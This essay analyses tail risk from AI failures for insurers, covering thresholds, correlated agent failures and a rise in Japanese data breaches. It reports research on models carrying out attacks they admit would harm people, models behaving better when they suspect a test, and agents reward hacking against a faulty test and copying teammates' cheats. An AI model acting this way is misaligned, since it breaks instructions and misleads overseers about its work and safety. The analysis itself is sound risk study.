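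Researchers can measure a kind of failure once they know about it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated scenarios around the behaviour and ran eight models on them. They also replayed the original situation with seven models. Six of the seven often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions weakens forecasts based on multiple-choice questions, such as Jones and colleagues' forecasts for power-seeking.

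Newer Anthropic models attacked less in these tests, but their reasoning more often included the possibility that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains the improvement. A low failure rate in simulation may therefore not carry over to real use, no matter how many scenarios researchers run.

### Thresholds

A gradual change in a system can produce a sudden change in harm. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI model completes each with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A record of incidents from a model that completes each step 50% of the time would give little idea of what a model at 95% could do.

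Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a sharper jump with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a gradual influence passes a critical point. A control parameter θ stands for something like computing power or the intensity of attacks, and it varies at random. The loss is

0 if θ is below the critical value θ_c, and g(x(θ)) if θ is at or above it

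where x is the state of the system, such as its degree of misalignment, and g turns that state into a loss. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is then effectively the probability that θ crosses the threshold, and that the losses have a power-law tail.

The argument assumes more than a threshold. It also needs x to grow without limit as θ approaches θ_c from above, so that systems barely past the threshold do the most damage. But in the paper's main example, x is proportional to √(θ − θ_c), which is zero at the threshold and grows slowly beyond it. If the loss equals x, a loss above y requires θ to exceed θ_c by y², up to a constant. A bell curve for θ then gives the losses a very light tail, and a power law for θ with index k gives them a power law with index 2k. Any heavy tail in this example therefore comes from the distribution of θ, not the threshold. Exceeding y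 also cannot stay equivalent to crossing the threshold as y grows, because the chance of exceeding y shrinks towards zero while the chance of crossing stays the same. Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to data.

Even if these objections hold, steady progress can sharply raise the share of AI systems that cross the threshold. Suppose θ varies between systems as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3 above the average. Then 0.13% of systems cross it. If progress raises the average by 1, the share becomes 2.3%, and if it rises by 1 again, 16%. The losses from systems below the threshold could look the same throughout. The losses from systems above it would form a separate group, like Sornette's dragon kings, or the distant second hump that a smoothness prior barely penalises when the analyst measures losses in dollars.

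Perrier recommends monitoring the control parameter instead of waiting for losses. This can work when researchers know what to measure. In the ten-step attack, they could test each step separately, and measuring a success rate of 80% takes only a few hundred trials. Before anyone had seen a complete attack, they could multiply the ten rates to estimate an 11% chance of success. The estimate would be wrong if success at one step made success at the next more likely, and this method would not help with a threshold that nobody had identified.

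### A thousand agents with the same average

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. They might fail independently, or they might all depend on one component and fail together.

| On any given day | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least 10 failures | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
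| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

If each failure costs $1 million, the company with the shared component loses $1 billion on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, while the other company will almost certainly never lose that much in a day. But testing a single agent gives a failure rate of 0.1% at both companies, and so does averaging over all the agents for a long enough period.

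A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety when failures are shared. By the 3/n rule, the company needs 3,000 days without a shared failure, more than eight years, to show that the daily probability of one is below 0.1%. Running a million agents instead of 1,000 would not shorten this period, because each day would still be one trial.

Real systems lie between these extremes. If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures among n agents is

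n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation for the 1,000 agents rises from 1 to 3.3. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions and notes that, for n independent customers, the spread of total costs relative to their average falls as 1/√n. With 100,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is a tenth of the average number of failures. If ρ is 0.01, it is 3.2 times the average, and adding more agents hardly reduces this ratio.

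Because the agents share components, a developer that finds the fault can repair it for all 1,000 at once. A company can also run several unrelated models so that one fault does not reach every agent. Neither measure helps much if the failures spread from one agent to the next.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work.

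The table shows results for the main model, GPT-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

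A safety test of single agents would have found the 7% but not the 94%. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached 12%.

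The planted cheater cannot explain all of this. At most six of the 191 other agents in each network, or 3%, were next to it, but 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat. Teammates' honest failures may be one reason. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Shared instructions had a similar effect. Among single agents, 30 of 68 cheated after reading an added sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

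So some of the cheating spread between agents, and some came from conditions they all shared. The experiments with planted records can separate the two because Vaid decided what each agent saw. Separating them is harder for observers of real systems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found. In another case, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

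Vaid's results do not show how often cheating starts in normal use, because most of the experiments planted the first cheat and every task contained a faulty test. The results also varied greatly. In the network experiments, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Failures that spread can produce a heavy tail even if each one is small. Suppose each failure causes a Poisson-distributed number of further failures, with mean R, and the supply of agents is unlimited.

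| R | Average total from one initial failure | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 40 |
| 1.1 | Infinite | 1 in 6 |

At R = 1, the total has a power-law tail with an index of 0.5. An analyst can derive this threshold without assuming that any single failure is large. Records from a period when R was 0.9 would consist almost entirely of small clusters and would provide little evidence about what happens at 1.1. The threshold also makes prevention look more promising, since warnings that reduced R from 1.1 to 0.9 would almost eliminate the largest cascades.

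### A rate that rose fivefold in a month

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports of personal data breaches a month from April to June 2026. It then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year. Those 16 days in October would have brought 55 reports at the previous fiscal year's rate and 162 at September's rate.

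A larger sample would not have fixed these forecasts. With 1,256 reports, the random error in the previous year's rate is about 3%, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of 15. The error formula applies only if the rate stays the same.

The size of the breaches changed less clearly than their number. Four of the 830 October breaches affected more than 10 million people, compared with two of the 1,264 between April and September. If large breaches made up the same share of reports throughout, there would be about a 17% chance of at least four of the six falling in October. But four such breaches in 16 days is more than 20 times the earlier daily rate.

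In October, 22 breaches affected at least a million people and four affected more than 10 million. The first count is 5.5 times the second, which implies a tail index of 0.74, the same as Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events. The exact match is partly luck, since only four breaches were in the top group, but it fits the idea that a tail can keep roughly the same shape while the frequency of events changes greatly.

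It is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI tools, but gives no count. It adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so several reports may describe a single attack. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, and they count breaches by the date companies report them, not the date they happen.

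Defenders change the rate too, by replacing models and fixing faults. In Vaid's experiments, switching the model cut the share of agents that copied an accepted cheat from more than 90% to zero. As with nuclear accidents, fixing the failures that appear may not prevent the extreme ones. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a fire insurer that has a fire costing about N million dollars every N^1.5 months. These figures imply a tail index of 1.5 and therefore a finite expected loss, although the essay claims it is infinite. The argument still has some force, because if the insurer prevented every fire of up to $25 million, it would eliminate 99% of the fires that cost at least $1 million but only 80% of the expected loss. It would also lose most of its warnings. One reader objected that small fires give no warning of disasters with unrelated causes, so preventing them would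 lose nothing.

Attackers also adapt to the defences, for example by rewording requests that a model refuses. Orlitsky told the National Academies workshop that methods like Good–Turing do not work in some competitive situations. An example is an attacker who looks for kinds of failure that defenders have not seen, because the past frequency of new kinds is then a poor predictor of their future frequency.

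### Better models and the data they need

An insurer can relax each of these assumptions with a more elaborate model. For new kinds of failure, it can use a mixture:

Q(x) = (1 − q) × Q_familiar(x) + q × Q_new(x)

The insurer can estimate the bulk of Q_familiar with a smoothness prior and q with Good–Turing. To estimate Q_new, it needs losses from many first-of-their-kind incidents and categories that stay the same from year to year. With 15 such incidents, it would have to take the tail of Q_new almost entirely from its prior. Fitting a mixture for thresholds requires even more, because the insurer must measure the control parameter and have losses from both sides of the critical value.

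When the incident rate changes over time, the insurer can apply a smoothness prior to the logarithm of the rate, penalising rapid changes as it does for the log density. The estimate then averages over a window of time, and a longer window reduces random error but increases bias. At ten incidents a year, a ten-year window contains 100 incidents and gives a random error of 10%, but most of those incidents come from obsolete systems. A six-month window contains five incidents and gives an error of 45%.

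A model that assumes a smooth rate would also adjust too slowly to a jump like Japan's. The insurer could instead use a model that allows sudden changes. If its incident rate rose fivefold, it would see about four incidents in the next month on average, and the old rate would produce four or more only 1% of the time. The insurer could therefore detect the change within a month or two, though it could not have predicted it. It would also need accurate incident dates and a measure of how much people use AI.

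For shared failures, Gomes recommends count models such as the negative binomial, which lets the variance exceed the mean. These models describe ordinary clustering well, but an insurer that has never recorded a failure of all 1,000 agents cannot estimate the probability of one from the variance of small clusters. A common-shock model estimates it more directly by giving each shared component its own failure probability. This requires records of which model, version and supplier each system used, including systems that did not fail. Japan's commission would need similar information to distinguish hundreds of separate attacks from a few attacks on cloud providers.

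Experiments can supply some of the data missing from the records. Researchers can plant a cheat and measure how far it spreads without waiting for one to occur, and repeat the test whenever a developer releases a new model. They would still need to know how often a first cheat appears among deployed agents to convert the result into an annual probability. Vaid leaves that question to future research.
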